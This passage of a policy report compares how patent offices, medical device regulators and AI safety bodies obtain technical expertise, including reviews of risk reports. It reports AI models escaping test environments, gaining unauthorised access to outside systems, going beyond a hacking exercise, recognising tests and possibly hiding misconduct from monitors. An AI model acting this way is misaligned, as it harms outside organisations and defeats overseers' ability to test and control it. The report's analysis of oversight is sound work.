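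Abramson joined the FDA as a consultant in June 2025. If he left the company at about that time, the one-year rule would have covered Annalise's clearance in March 2026, because an application for one product is clearly a specific matter. It is less clear whether the rule would have covered the petition, since the exemption would have applied to many manufacturers. The rule normally doesn't cover general policy on radiology AI, although such policy could be worth more to a company than any single clearance. Radiology Business does not mention a recusal or suggest that he took part in either decision.

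Officials also leave agencies for industry. In December 2025 Aguilar reported that Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain implant company, had hired David McMullen, who directed the FDA office that regulates it. Officials negotiating for a job must stay out of matters that affect the prospective employer. After they leave, they can never represent the new employer before the government on a specific matter they worked on personally and substantially, such as a particular application. They can generally still give advice behind the scenes, so a company that hires a former official can learn how the agency is likely to judge its evidence.

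Recusal also deprives the agency of some of the expertise it hired. An official who came from an AI imaging company knows that company's products best but has to leave its applications to someone else. The official can usually still review competitors' applications, where the inside knowledge is useful, but lingering loyalty to the old employer could make the review too strict. An agency with specialists from several companies can give each application to someone with no connection to it. After the 2025 staff losses, a small FDA team may have nobody else to take an application when a specialist is recused.

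## How do agencies borrow expertise they lack?

Most examiners will never work alongside a machine learning specialist, so agencies also borrow knowledge from colleagues in other units, outside experts, private companies and, recently, AI assistants. These arrangements differ in who supplies the knowledge and who makes the decision.

Suppose an applicant reports that its model is 95% accurate on held-out test data. The examiner wants to know whether the test cases differed enough from the training cases for the figure to hold elsewhere. The examiner could be a patent office chemist reading about a model that predicts compounds' properties, or a device reviewer reading about one that interprets brain scans.

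| Who supplies the knowledge | Who decides | What happens to the question |
|---|---|---|
| A specialist in the same agency | The examiner | The specialist reads the file and can answer follow-up questions |
| An advisory committee | The agency | The committee discusses what a fair test would be for that type of product |
| Volunteers from the public | The examiner | Volunteers look for earlier publications that bear on it |
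| A private assessment company | The company | The company's staff answer it themselves |
| An AI assistant | The examiner | The examiner gets an answer at once but may be unable to judge it |

### Specialists on call

The Japan Patent Office set up a team to support AI examinations in January 2021. Its specialists answer colleagues' questions and pool what they learn from different fields. At first, only offices that often handled AI had these specialists, but every examination office has had one since October 2023, according to the Japan Patent Office's *System for the Team Supporting AI Examinations to be Enhanced* (2023).

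The specialist could explain to the chemist that testing a model on close relatives of its training compounds reveals little about how it will perform on an unfamiliar compound. A specialist who isn't sure could ask the three outside AI advisers the Japan Patent Office has had since April 2024. All three are professors, and they train examiners and answer inquiries. The office's *New Position for External Experts Called AI Advisors to be Established* (2024) reports that the number of specialists grew from 13 to 39.

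The Japan Patent Office has one specialist for every 43 of its 1,669 patent examiners. It reports that Japan received about 10,300 AI-related applications in 2022. If examiners asked one question about each, a specialist would get about five a week, which seems manageable. The load would be much heavier in electronics than in a field like civil engineering. In its descriptions of the team, the office doesn't say how many questions examiners ask or how often the answers change a decision.

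FDA reviewers can consult the device centre's engineering laboratories, which lost nearly a quarter of their staff in 2025, and its Digital Health Center of Excellence. Device centre director Michelle Tarver said in April 2026 that the digital health centre coordinates policy and expertise across the whole agency (Craven 2026, *MedCon*). The FDA's *Digital Health Center of Excellence* lists access to specialised expertise and consistent policy among the digital health centre's aims. The reviewing division still decides each application.

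A central team sees similar problems from many divisions and can give every division the same answer. Japan's arrangement puts the specialist closer to the examiner, which probably makes it easier for the examiner to ask a question that might sound foolish.

Specialist advice is also more useful before a company runs its study. Tarver encourages companies with complex new technology to meet with the FDA before they apply, which she compared to a "show and tell". If a specialist asks at that meeting which hospitals will supply the test scans, the company can still add others. Once the study is finished, the specialist can only point out the flaw.

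### Committees and volunteers

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, met in November 2024 to discuss devices that use generative AI and in November 2025 to discuss such devices for mental health. The agency doesn't have to follow its advice. Such a committee could recommend that companies always test their devices at hospitals that supplied no training data, which would help every later reviewer. But it meets too rarely to answer a reviewer's questions about individual files. An academic on a fellowship inside the agency could answer them during the fellowship.

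The USPTO sought help from a much wider group of experts through Peer-to-Patent, which it launched with New York Law School in 2007. With the applicants' consent, volunteers read published patent applications for software, searched for earlier work and discussed it online. The project then sent the examiner up to ten of the best items. More than 2,000 people registered for the first year, most of them computer professionals, according to Nextgov's *USPTO encouraged by peer patent review* (2008).

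Harvey's *Pilot Concerning Public Submission of Peer Reviewed Prior Art* reports that, of 26 examiners who answered a survey, 92% would have welcomed another application with volunteers' material and 59% found the material helpful. One wrote that using the volunteers' notes was like asking another examiner how they interpreted a claim. But only 36% had used the material in a rejection, and 24% said it included something their own search had not found.

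*Evaluation of the Peer to Patent Pilot Program*, a USPTO-sponsored student project by Loiselle, Lynch and Sherrerd, examined the first decisions on 125 applications. Volunteers submitted 438 items, and examiners used them to reject 26 of the applications, or 21%. The examiners might have rejected some of these on other grounds anyway, so the figure doesn't show how many decisions the volunteers changed. The patent office temporarily lost some of the submissions.

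In *The Unintended Consequences of Crowd-sourced Patent Examination*, Mitra-Kahn and Kim tried to isolate the pilot's effect by comparing its 225 applications with 580 similar ones. The office approved about the same share of each group. But applicants had chosen whether to join the pilot, so the groups may have differed from the start.

To get around this, Mitra-Kahn and Kim used delays in paperwork. Participants got an early first decision at no extra charge, which appealed most to applicants whose publication had already been held up, for example by a missing drawing. If such delays are unrelated to the quality of the invention, they can roughly substitute for random selection.

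By this method, the pilot lowered an application's chance of approval by about 35 percentage points, but the estimate is so imprecise that it barely differs statistically from zero. Applicants in the pilot also asked to continue after a final rejection about 1.5 more times each, compared with an average of 0.6 times across all the applications. Examiners searched more after their first decision. Within the pilot, applications that attracted more material from volunteers were no more likely to fail.

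Mitra-Kahn and Kim suspect that the pilot made examiners behave differently regardless of what the volunteers sent, and that public review gave applicants false confidence in their inventions. One weakness of their method is that an applicant who forgets a drawing may also have written a worse application. Even so, their results are a reason not to judge an advice scheme by how much examiners enjoy it. The USPTO ended the pilot in 2011.

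In April 2016, the USPTO began sending examiners material from legal disputes, emailing them when a competitor had challenged a patent related to an application they were reviewing. Examiners cited documents from the challenge 46% of the time, according to Mondaq's *USPTO Presents Results of Post Grant Outcomes Pilot*. This rate is not quite comparable with Peer-to-Patent's, since documents about a closely related patent are likely to be relevant. But the competitor also had a financial reason to search hard, which most Peer-to-Patent volunteers did not.

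### Private assessors in Europe

In the European Union, a government official may never consider the question about test cases. Manufacturers of all but the lowest-risk devices normally hire a notified body, usually a private company that a national authority has approved to assess devices. The notified body's staff read the file, decide whether the evidence is good enough, and issue or refuse the certificate the manufacturer needs to sell the device.

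Because notified bodies examine devices, governments don't need their own specialists for each one, but the manufacturer chooses and pays the body that examines its device. A notified body that often refuses certificates could lose customers to a more lenient one. It could also lose its government approval if it certified dangerous products, but that penalty would come much later than the loss of a customer, if it came at all.

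The EU tightened its medical device rules in 2017 after scandals over breast implants and metal hips. *EU's Medical Device Expert Panels* (Watson and Richmond, 2024) recounts that one manufacturer, Poly Implant Prothèse, had filled breast implants with industrial-grade silicone. An honest assessor who relied on the manufacturer's documents could also have missed the silicone, so the case doesn't prove that payment corrupted the assessment.

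Under the new rules, the notified body must send its clinical assessment of certain high-risk devices to a panel of independent experts before it issues a certificate. The panel's screeners have 21 days to decide whether the device needs a full opinion, and the panel then has 60 days to write one, according to Clinical Leader (2023). The notified body may disregard the opinion but must publicly justify doing so.

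The European Medicines Agency (EMA) coordinates the panels. In 2025 the panels screened 115 applications and decided that 11 needed an opinion, according to EMA's *Medical devices*. The procedure covers implants in the highest risk class and some devices that put medicines into the body or remove them. A program that only reads brain scans falls into neither group, so the notified body's view of its test data would normally be final.

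Most of the panels' first ten opinions recommended more clinical data and another look at the device's risks, according to Citeline's *Ten Expert Panel Opinions Published*, although a notified body had already assessed each device. The screeners pick out the most worrying files, so these ten opinions can't show the average quality of notified bodies' work.

The panels also lack some kinds of expertise. Watson and Richmond scored the members of four panels from 0 to 2 on their training in different subjects. The panels' averages ranged from 1.64 to 2.00 for clinical training, but from 0.12 to 0.55 for engineering and other technical training. All ten opinions dealt entirely or mainly with clinical evidence. The members received only clinical documents, and a few panels with doubts about matters such as battery performance said they lacked the information to assess them. A panel of surgeons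 could well ask for more patients in a study without asking whether the software had been trained on scans from the same hospitals.

A notified body with doubts can attach conditions to a certificate, such as finishing a study after the device goes on sale. *Survey of Notified Bodies reveals very limited use of conditional certification* found that few do this for high-risk devices. The evidence before sale can also be thin. According to *Gaps in the evidence underpinning high-risk medical devices in Europe*, a manufacturer may rely on publications about similar devices and include no trial of its own.

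The evidence here does not establish whether notified bodies are more lenient than government reviewers would be. An authority could test this by giving the same files to a notified body and to its own reviewers and comparing the results.

### Can an AI assistant fill the gap?

Examiners can ask an AI assistant as many basic questions as they need, and it has no customers of its own to lose. The FDA introduced an assistant called Elsa in June 2025. By that December, the agency said more than 70% of its staff had used it, with the device centre among the heaviest users, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA says Agentic AI is used for premarket reviews, inspections, and more*. The FDA had also begun offering staff optional AI agents, which plan and carry out several steps by themselves, for work that includes reviewing products before sale.

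The 70% figure includes anyone who has used Elsa, perhaps only to shorten an email. It doesn't measure how often the tool flagged a problem that a reviewer had missed, or led a reviewer to investigate one that didn't exist.

Current models have far more knowledge of machine learning than most examiners, and can explain in seconds why testing at the same hospitals might inflate a score. It is harder to measure whether they also have an expert's judgement. In August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton tested this in *TASTE* by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer.

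Baig and colleagues used a model to write 135 proposals and recruited ten safety researchers to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers read each proposal, first alone and then in pairs that discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. They then built a test of 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher had scored the proposals at least two points apart and had felt strongly confident after discussion.

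The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the researcher's favourite 60% of the time, while other researchers' scores agreed with the favourite an estimated 77% of the time. Random guessing over 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so the best model was barely distinguishable from chance, and the others did no better than chance. Fable 5 improved when it reasoned for longer, from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort.

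Some of the models' mistakes were mechanical. Swapping the order of two proposals could move a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, although they were instructed not to. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *TASTE* objected that neither side had really tried, because the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and the model wrote little and could not search the web.

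The result is still a poor guide to how well an assistant would check an application for omissions. Nobody yet knows which research proposals would have turned out best, so Baig and colleagues had to use experts' preferences as the right answers, and those experts agreed with one another only 53% of the time before discussion. Whether an application gives separate results for each hospital has a definite answer, and if the assistant cites a page for those results, the examiner can check it.

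*Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) found a similar divide when AI judges scored research proposals. Their scores were closest to those of human reviewers on detail and clarity, and further away on novelty and feasibility. Models also do much better when they can learn from measurable results. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed machine learning experiments and learned from the outcomes, and Claude Opus 5.5 matched the scores of the best human experts with less than half the computation.

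Answering the question about test cases takes both a search for omissions and a judgement of research. An assistant can list the hospitals that supplied training and test scans and point out any overlap. Whether the remaining hospitals are different enough depends on their scanners and patients, and on what the product is for. Experts might disagree about that, and an examiner who can't judge their arguments has the same problem with the assistant's.

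An examiner also can't easily check an assistant's statement that nothing is missing. The agency would have to know beforehand how often the assistant overlooks problems. The FDA could measure this from its own records, which include both the original applications and the letters in which its reviewers listed the problems. It could give the assistant several hundred old applications and count how many of those problems the assistant finds. Specialists would need to look at any additional problems it raised, since the reviewers might have missed some real ones.

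### Knowing when to ask, whom to trust and what to do next

All the arrangements that leave the decision to the examiner share a weakness. They depend on a non-specialist to notice that a question needs an expert, choose a reliable one and act correctly on the answer.

The hardest part of borrowing expertise may be noticing that it is needed. The examiner in *Kirti* was confident but wrong in demanding an algorithm that any practitioner could have supplied. Access to a specialist helps only examiners who have doubts. The EU avoids this problem for certain devices by making consultation compulsory. A patent office could also require consultation for any application that relies on a model's predictions in place of measurements, a feature that an examiner can recognise without understanding the model.

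An agency could also have its specialists review a random sample of files for which examiners didn't ask for help. If the specialists reviewed 100 files and found a serious technical mistake in 12, the agency would know that its examiners weren't asking for help often enough.

Choosing which expert to trust is difficult even when all of them are well qualified. In the data behind TASTE, researchers who felt strongly confident before discussion agreed with others only 59% of the time. After discussion, the figure was 68%. That figure measures agreement with researchers who had not taken part in the discussion, so the rise does not simply reflect colleagues persuading each other. The samples were small (76 comparisons before discussion and 65 after), but an agency facing a difficult question would probably do better to have two experts discuss it than to rely on one who sounds certain.

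Experts with opposing interests can also help agencies. In ordinary examination, the only outside expert is usually the applicant's, but when a competitor challenges a granted US patent, both sides can submit expert testimony and test results. In a presentation on such cases, USPTO (2024) reported that this material improved understanding of the technology.

Good advice can also fail because the recipient can't use it. At a workshop in December 2025, notified bodies complained that some expert panels' concerns were too broad to show what the manufacturer had to fix, according to EMA's *Highlights from the 3rd Expert Panels and Notified Bodies workshop* (2025). The procedure gave the notified bodies no way to ask for clarification, and the panels never learned whether anyone had acted on their opinions.

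For the brain scan program, an expert could tell the reviewer to ask the company for separate results from the hospitals that supplied no training scans, and to come back if those results show sensitivity below 80% or include fewer than 100 strokes. This would be more useful than saying "the validation is weak", because a non-specialist could follow the instructions without further help. If the agency records the question, the answer and whether the decision changed, it can learn over time which advice was worth seeking.

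## What expertise do AI safety regulators need?

Here, an AI safety regulator is any public body that assesses whether the most advanced AI systems are safe, including bodies that can't impose penalties. Officials at these bodies often have no agreed list of what to ask for, whereas a medical device reviewer who asks for results from each hospital can tell whether the company has supplied them.

### What developers ask regulators to believe

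Developers make three main claims about a new model: that it lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would stop people or the model itself from doing serious harm, and that it behaves as intended. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains all three. Its section on misalignment, which is when models act on aims their developer did not intend, makes eight numbered claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. Another is that Anthropic is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment that affects all of a model's behaviour.

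It is much harder to show that a model lacks an ability than that it has one. One success proves the ability, but a failure may only mean that the tester gave the model poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools. A model may also fail by chance. If it fails all 100 attempts at a dangerous task, its true success rate could still be as high as 3%. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 attempts without a success.

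Claims about safeguards depend on how skilled the testers were at getting around them and whether the safeguards were switched on. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of the classifiers it runs to screen for dangerous uses. The gap concerned chemical and biological weapons, and the company had not noticed it earlier.

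Unlike stroke software, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would, which complicates any claim that it behaves as intended. This was a main concern for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic report in March 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended. It found that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which leaves less evidence for a human or an automated monitor to check.

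### How the decision differs from patents, devices and purchases

| | Patent | Medical device | Purchase | Advanced AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a defined task? | Yes, compare the patent claims with earlier work and the disclosure rules | Yes, the stated intended use | Yes, if the agency defines its need well | Only for individual tests, since the model can do many things |
| Is there an earlier product to compare? | Earlier publications | Usually a predicate device | The current method or a competing product | The previous model, which may have had fewer abilities |
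| Can anyone measure the outcome? | Only indirectly | Often, against specialists' diagnoses | Often, if the agency collects the data | Sometimes for abilities and safeguards, but not for a rare catastrophe |
| Is there a second chance after release? | A court can cancel the patent | A recall, perhaps after injuries | The agency can cancel, if the contract allows it | The developer can withdraw a model it hosts, but not copies that others have downloaded |
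| Will a rival challenge the claim? | Often, if the patent is valuable | Seldom, because the file is mostly confidential | Losing bidders may | Outsiders can test a released model, but seldom see the internal evidence |

Much of the difficulty comes from the lack of a defined task. The FDA could assess Annalise as a program that moves urgent scans up a list, without judging whether it could safely rule out a stroke. A regulator can't limit its assessment of a general-purpose model in this way, because the same model may write software, advise a chemist and operate a computer by itself. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that it is too early to speak of "verifying" or "auditing" the risk of losing control of AI. Companies don't make standardised claims about this risk that anyone could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled methods for measuring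 it.

Comparing a new model with an earlier one can help regulators, much as comparing a new medical device with a predicate device does. Anthropic cited its experience with previous models as one argument against hidden misalignment, but listed as a limitation that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. A safe predecessor therefore provides the weakest evidence when the new model is a large advance, which is also when the regulator most needs evidence.

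Harm can also occur before anyone decides whether to release a model. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. A regulator that, like the FDA, waited for an application to sell the product would have acted too late to prevent any of these incidents.

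Patent examination is no better than AI safety regulation on one of the five points, since nobody can directly observe whether an office should have granted a patent. But the harm from a patent examiner's mistake is usually financial, and a later court ruling can limit it. AI safety regulators also lack a good measure of the outcome, and their mistakes could lead to irreversible harm.

### Who does this work in the EU, Britain and the United States

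The European Commission's AI Office has the strongest legal powers of the three main bodies. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. It has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In 2025 the Commission put the office's staff at more than 125, including lawyers, economists, policy specialists and assistants as well as technologists.

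The UK AISI is part of a government department and tests models before release, but it has no legal power to block a release. It had more than 100 technical staff in 2025. This figure can't be compared directly with the AI Office's, which counts all staff. Still, the AISI seems to have had more people who could run an evaluation, and the AI Office more who could enforce a law.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the measurement agency NIST, evaluates models under voluntary agreements with developers and can't fine them. Congress provided up to $10 million for its predecessor in 2024, which would pay for perhaps a few dozen specialists. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have since pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators.

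The AI Act also gives the AI Office a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts. They advise on how to evaluate models and on which models pose systemic risks, meaning risks large enough to affect the whole EU market or society. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, it can send the office a "qualified alert", and the Commission may then investigate. National authorities, which enforce other parts of the Act, can also ask the panel for help.

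The panel can raise alerts, whereas the EU's medical device panels give opinions only on files that a notified body sends them. But an expert outside the office has to learn of a problem before raising an alert, and the most useful evidence may be held by a company. The panel can therefore strengthen the office's permanent staff, but it does not replace the people who obtain and read the files.

The hacking incidents have given the AI Office its first major test. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews. The questions covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor use of their models. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in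 January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The case needs several kinds of expertise. Deciding that the documents were insufficient takes careful reading and a clear idea of what a full account would contain. Working out how an agent escaped takes a security engineer. Lawyers must decide whether the Act applies, because it exempts research and the incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the escapes could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act reaches that far.

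### What a generalist could find in a risk report

METR's review of Anthropic's August report shows what specialists can add. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause it. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

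A regulator that recorded only METR's agreement would miss the most important part of the review, which is why the model was judged safe. If the reason is that the model isn't very capable, the judgment may not apply to the next one. Safeguards that work give the regulator better grounds to expect them to work again, though it would still have to test them against a stronger model.

An official with no machine learning background could have found some weaknesses in Anthropic's report from its structure. Anthropic concludes that undetected, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", based on four arguments that individually support only "unlikely", "somewhat unlikely", "somewhat unlikely" and "unlikely". Together, the four can support the stronger conclusion only if they don't share a weakness.

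Suppose the official starts with a 20% chance that a model has this problem, which is odds of one to four, and each of four arguments halves the odds. If the arguments are independent, the odds fall to one to 64, a chance of about 1.5%. If all four would fail for the same reason, such as the model recognising tests and hiding its behaviour, they may be worth little more than one argument, which would leave the chance at about 11%. Anthropic lists the possibility that the model recognises its tests among its own limitations. An official can ask the company which arguments would still hold in that case, but a specialist would have to judge the answer.

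The same official could have questioned a number elsewhere in the report. Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that the company thought an overall factor above 2 seemed plausible. Using figures from that version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. Anyone who asked for the margin of error would have learned that the public wording sounded firmer than the private estimate. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

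A generalist could not have reached METR's main conclusions this way. The reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested because they had seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version. That judgment required access to the examples, which an expert with only the public report would not have had, and knowledge of what a good monitor should catch, which an official with the private report would probably have lacked.

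Even a team with both can remain unsure. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to much more of its private data but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were uncertain how to combine it. A government body with a legal right to documents could at least decide which evidence to keep secret. METR's October review was also "relatively lightweight" and drew only on the internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto its publication, though it redacted nothing.

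Some useful checks need persistence more than knowledge of AI. Anthropic first used an AI agent to search about 141,000 test transcripts for hacking incidents, and found three. The search missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Staff found that set, which contained a fourth incident, while assembling records for METR, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. An official can start the same process by asking for a complete list of tests and comparing it with the records supplied.

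### How cryptographers assessed an attack in two weeks

Cryptography offers a more encouraging example. On 16 November 2026, Anthropic shared with several cryptographers some results that an unreleased model had found about lattices, the mathematical structures behind many encryption systems meant to resist quantum computers. The most prominent result was a new quantum attack on some of these systems. Two weeks later, the cryptographers' group, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), which concluded that the attack fell far short of breaking the US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. On 3 December, NIST, which issues those standards, said it had assessed the results and remained confident in both standards.

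A computer had checked every step of the proofs, so the panel could concentrate on what they meant for systems in use. This is still a job for a specialist, as the attack's running time shows. For one family of lattices with a fixed number of components, the number of steps grows roughly as

n^(c × log n)

where n is the size of each component and c is a constant that the formula leaves open. The US standards use n = 256. An official who took c to be 1 and used logarithms to base 2 would get 256^8, or 2^64 steps, and might conclude that a powerful computer could break the standards. But the panel found that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far below the attack's true cost against the weakest versions of the standards. The official's answer would be too small by a factor of more than 2^900.

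The panel also noticed that the attack gains its advantage as n grows, whereas the US standards increase security by adding components while keeping n at 256. A checklist would have led a non-specialist to notice this only if a cryptographer had written it for this attack.

Several things made the quick assessment possible, most of which NIST could not have bought in December. It had been evaluating replacement algorithms for nearly a decade, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026). It also employs its own cryptographers. *Considerations for Achieving Cryptographic Agility* (2025), on replacing algorithms quickly, has eleven authors, seven of whom worked at NIST. NIST also runs a public forum where researchers discuss candidate systems. When Anthropic found an attack on HAWK, a candidate for digital signatures, in July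 2026, it announced the result there on the same day, according to The Hacker News (2026). Outside experts therefore knew the designs, the earlier attacks and one another before the November results arrived.

The experts also had a common measure, the number of steps needed to recover a key. Anthropic estimated that its July attack cut that number from 2^64 to 2^38 for HAWK's smallest version, a factor of about 67 million. Cryptographers could dispute the estimate, but they agreed on what it measured. People who assess AI safety have no common measure of how likely a model is to resist human control.

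Standing experts didn't find these weaknesses themselves. HAWK was still a candidate in NIST's competition when an AI model found the attack, using a mathematical symmetry that nobody had exploited before, The Quantum Insider reports. Specialists may therefore be better at judging a problem they are shown than at discovering one. The panel asked AI companies to report which systems they tried to attack, which ones resisted and how much effort they made. This information would help experts interpret a failure to find an attack, and a device reviewer would want the same information about unreported trials.

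An outside panel also can't help with evidence it isn't allowed to see. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that both companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They reported these to the US government and consulted it on what to make public. A government needs some experts of its own for such cases, but it can lose them. A NIST official told CyberScoop that the agency had made progress "in spite of" recent staff losses and would be further ahead if it had kept those staff.

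### Which tasks need a specialist

The choice between generalists and specialists looks different for each part of the work:

| Task | Example | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness checks | Compare the list of tests with the results supplied | A trained generalist |
| Statistics | Ask for margins of error and the number of attempts | A generalist for routine questions, a statistician for unusual designs |
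| Test design | Decide what would show that a model can't help to build a weapon | A machine learning specialist with an expert on weapons |
| Model evaluation | Find instructions and tools that bring out a hidden ability | A specialist, though a generalist can repeat a scripted test |
| Security | Work out whether an agent could leave its test environment | A security specialist |
| Law | Decide whether the research exemption applies | A lawyer, with technical advice |
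| Inspection | Confirm that safeguards are running and that staff respond to alerts | A trained inspector, with a specialist for technical systems |

The FDA's letter to Innolitics is the best support for the first two rows, since many of its questions needed only careful reading and some statistics. The letter doesn't show that generalists would have thought of the questions without a specialist's guidance, but an agency can record such questions and reuse them. The patent examiner's mistake in *Kirti* shows the danger of letting a non-specialist decide which omissions matter.

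The evidence suggests that regulators need technical expertise to test AI systems. City officials who asked vendors for R-squared values didn't know what a good value was, and NIST needed years of specialist work to build its face recognition tests. Evaluating an advanced model is even harder, because the tester is looking for behaviour that nobody has specified.

Specialists also need somebody to check their precautions. The UK AISI tested the model Claude Mythos 5 with a hacking exercise and deliberately left internet access on, as was the institute's standard practice at the time. In 9 of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 35%), the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute has some of the most experienced evaluators in any government,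 but an inspector with no AI background could have asked what would happen if the model attacked the wrong computer.

### A small expert core or a mostly specialist staff?

Supporters of a small core of specialists can point out that many of the known failures in 2026 were ordinary. A test network had an internet connection it should not have had, a safeguard had a gap for eleven months, and a search left out some records. Trained inspectors could look for all of these while a few specialists designed tests and judged the hardest evidence. Japan's patent office already keeps a few AI specialists on call in a similar way.

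A regulator could afford more than a tiny core of evaluators. Anthropic gave a six-member METR team nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk assessors have, according to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (春夏冬, 2026). A regulator that wanted a team of that size at each of five developers would need 30 evaluators, plus security engineers and test designers. This is a rough estimate, because a large company may need more than one team.

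But ordinary failures may dominate the list partly because they are the easiest to discover, and nobody knows how many subtle ones went unnoticed. Another reason for a mostly specialist staff is the small number of files. A patent office needs thousands of examiners because it receives hundreds of thousands of applications. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, and a single risk report can run to 186 pages of unfamiliar argument. With so few files, a regulator can have a specialist read every one instead of relying on a generalist to notice when to ask for help.

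AI assistants may strengthen this case. They are better at finding omissions than at judging research, so they could take over some of the generalists' routine checks and leave the harder questions to people. Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that an earlier scan had flagged, far more than any inspectorate could read. However, a regulator that uses a developer's own model to check that developer has to consider whether the model might miss, or hide, its own misconduct, so it would need people to check a sample.

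A more basic objection is that experience with devices and patents doesn't transfer to AI safety. Unlike a program that detects strokes, an AI model might adjust its behaviour to pass a test. FDA reviewers can also check an application against a stated use and an earlier product, while AI safety regulators are still working out which tests are meaningful. If this objection is right, a generalist who has learned to check a file carefully might approve a complete, well-organised report whose tests measure the wrong thing.

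The objection holds for AI models but is much weaker for the companies that develop them. Like device manufacturers, AI developers choose which results to submit, describe them in favourable terms and know more than the official who reads them, so the earlier record is a reasonable guide to those problems. It is little help in deciding whether a model has hidden an ability, and nothing in it suggests that a short course would prepare a generalist to make that judgement.

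On balance, specialists are therefore better suited to test design, model evaluation and security, while generalists can do much of the work on records, law and inspection. Specialists should also see every major file, even those the generalists have no doubts about. The number of each that a regulator needs is still a guess, but METR's reviews could help refine it. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR found that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion. A regulator could give that report to trained generalists who haven't seen the review and count how many of METR's objections they raise.

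## How can a regulator far from technology hubs find that expertise?

AI specialists tend to live near AI companies and large universities, but every member state is expected to employ some under the European Union's AI Act. Each of the 27 states must name at least one notifying authority, which approves the organisations that certify high-risk products, and at least one market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems already on the market. These national authorities oversee products that use AI, such as software that screens job applicants, while the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models.

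### What the law asks of national authorities

Article 70 of the EU AI Act (*Designation of national competent authorities and single points of contact*, ai-act-law.eu) requires national authorities to have enough permanent staff with "an in-depth understanding of AI technologies". They must also understand data, privacy, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, health and safety risks, and the relevant standards and laws. The article sets no minimum number of staff and does not define "in-depth". Governments must review these needs every year and tell the Commission every two years whether resources are adequate, so each government assesses its own resources.

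Market surveillance authorities can demand a company's documentation, data sets and source code, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. These powers are of limited use to an authority that has nobody who can read the code.

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities, and most missed the deadline. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) reported that the Commission's list of national contact points covered only 8 of the 27 states in March 2026. By 17 June, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act, counted 9 states that had named both kinds of authority, 12 that had made partial progress and 6 that had named neither. Italy was the only large country among the nine. Small states such as Cyprus, Malta and Lithuania had finished before France and Germany, probably because giving an existing office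 a new title is quick and cheap.

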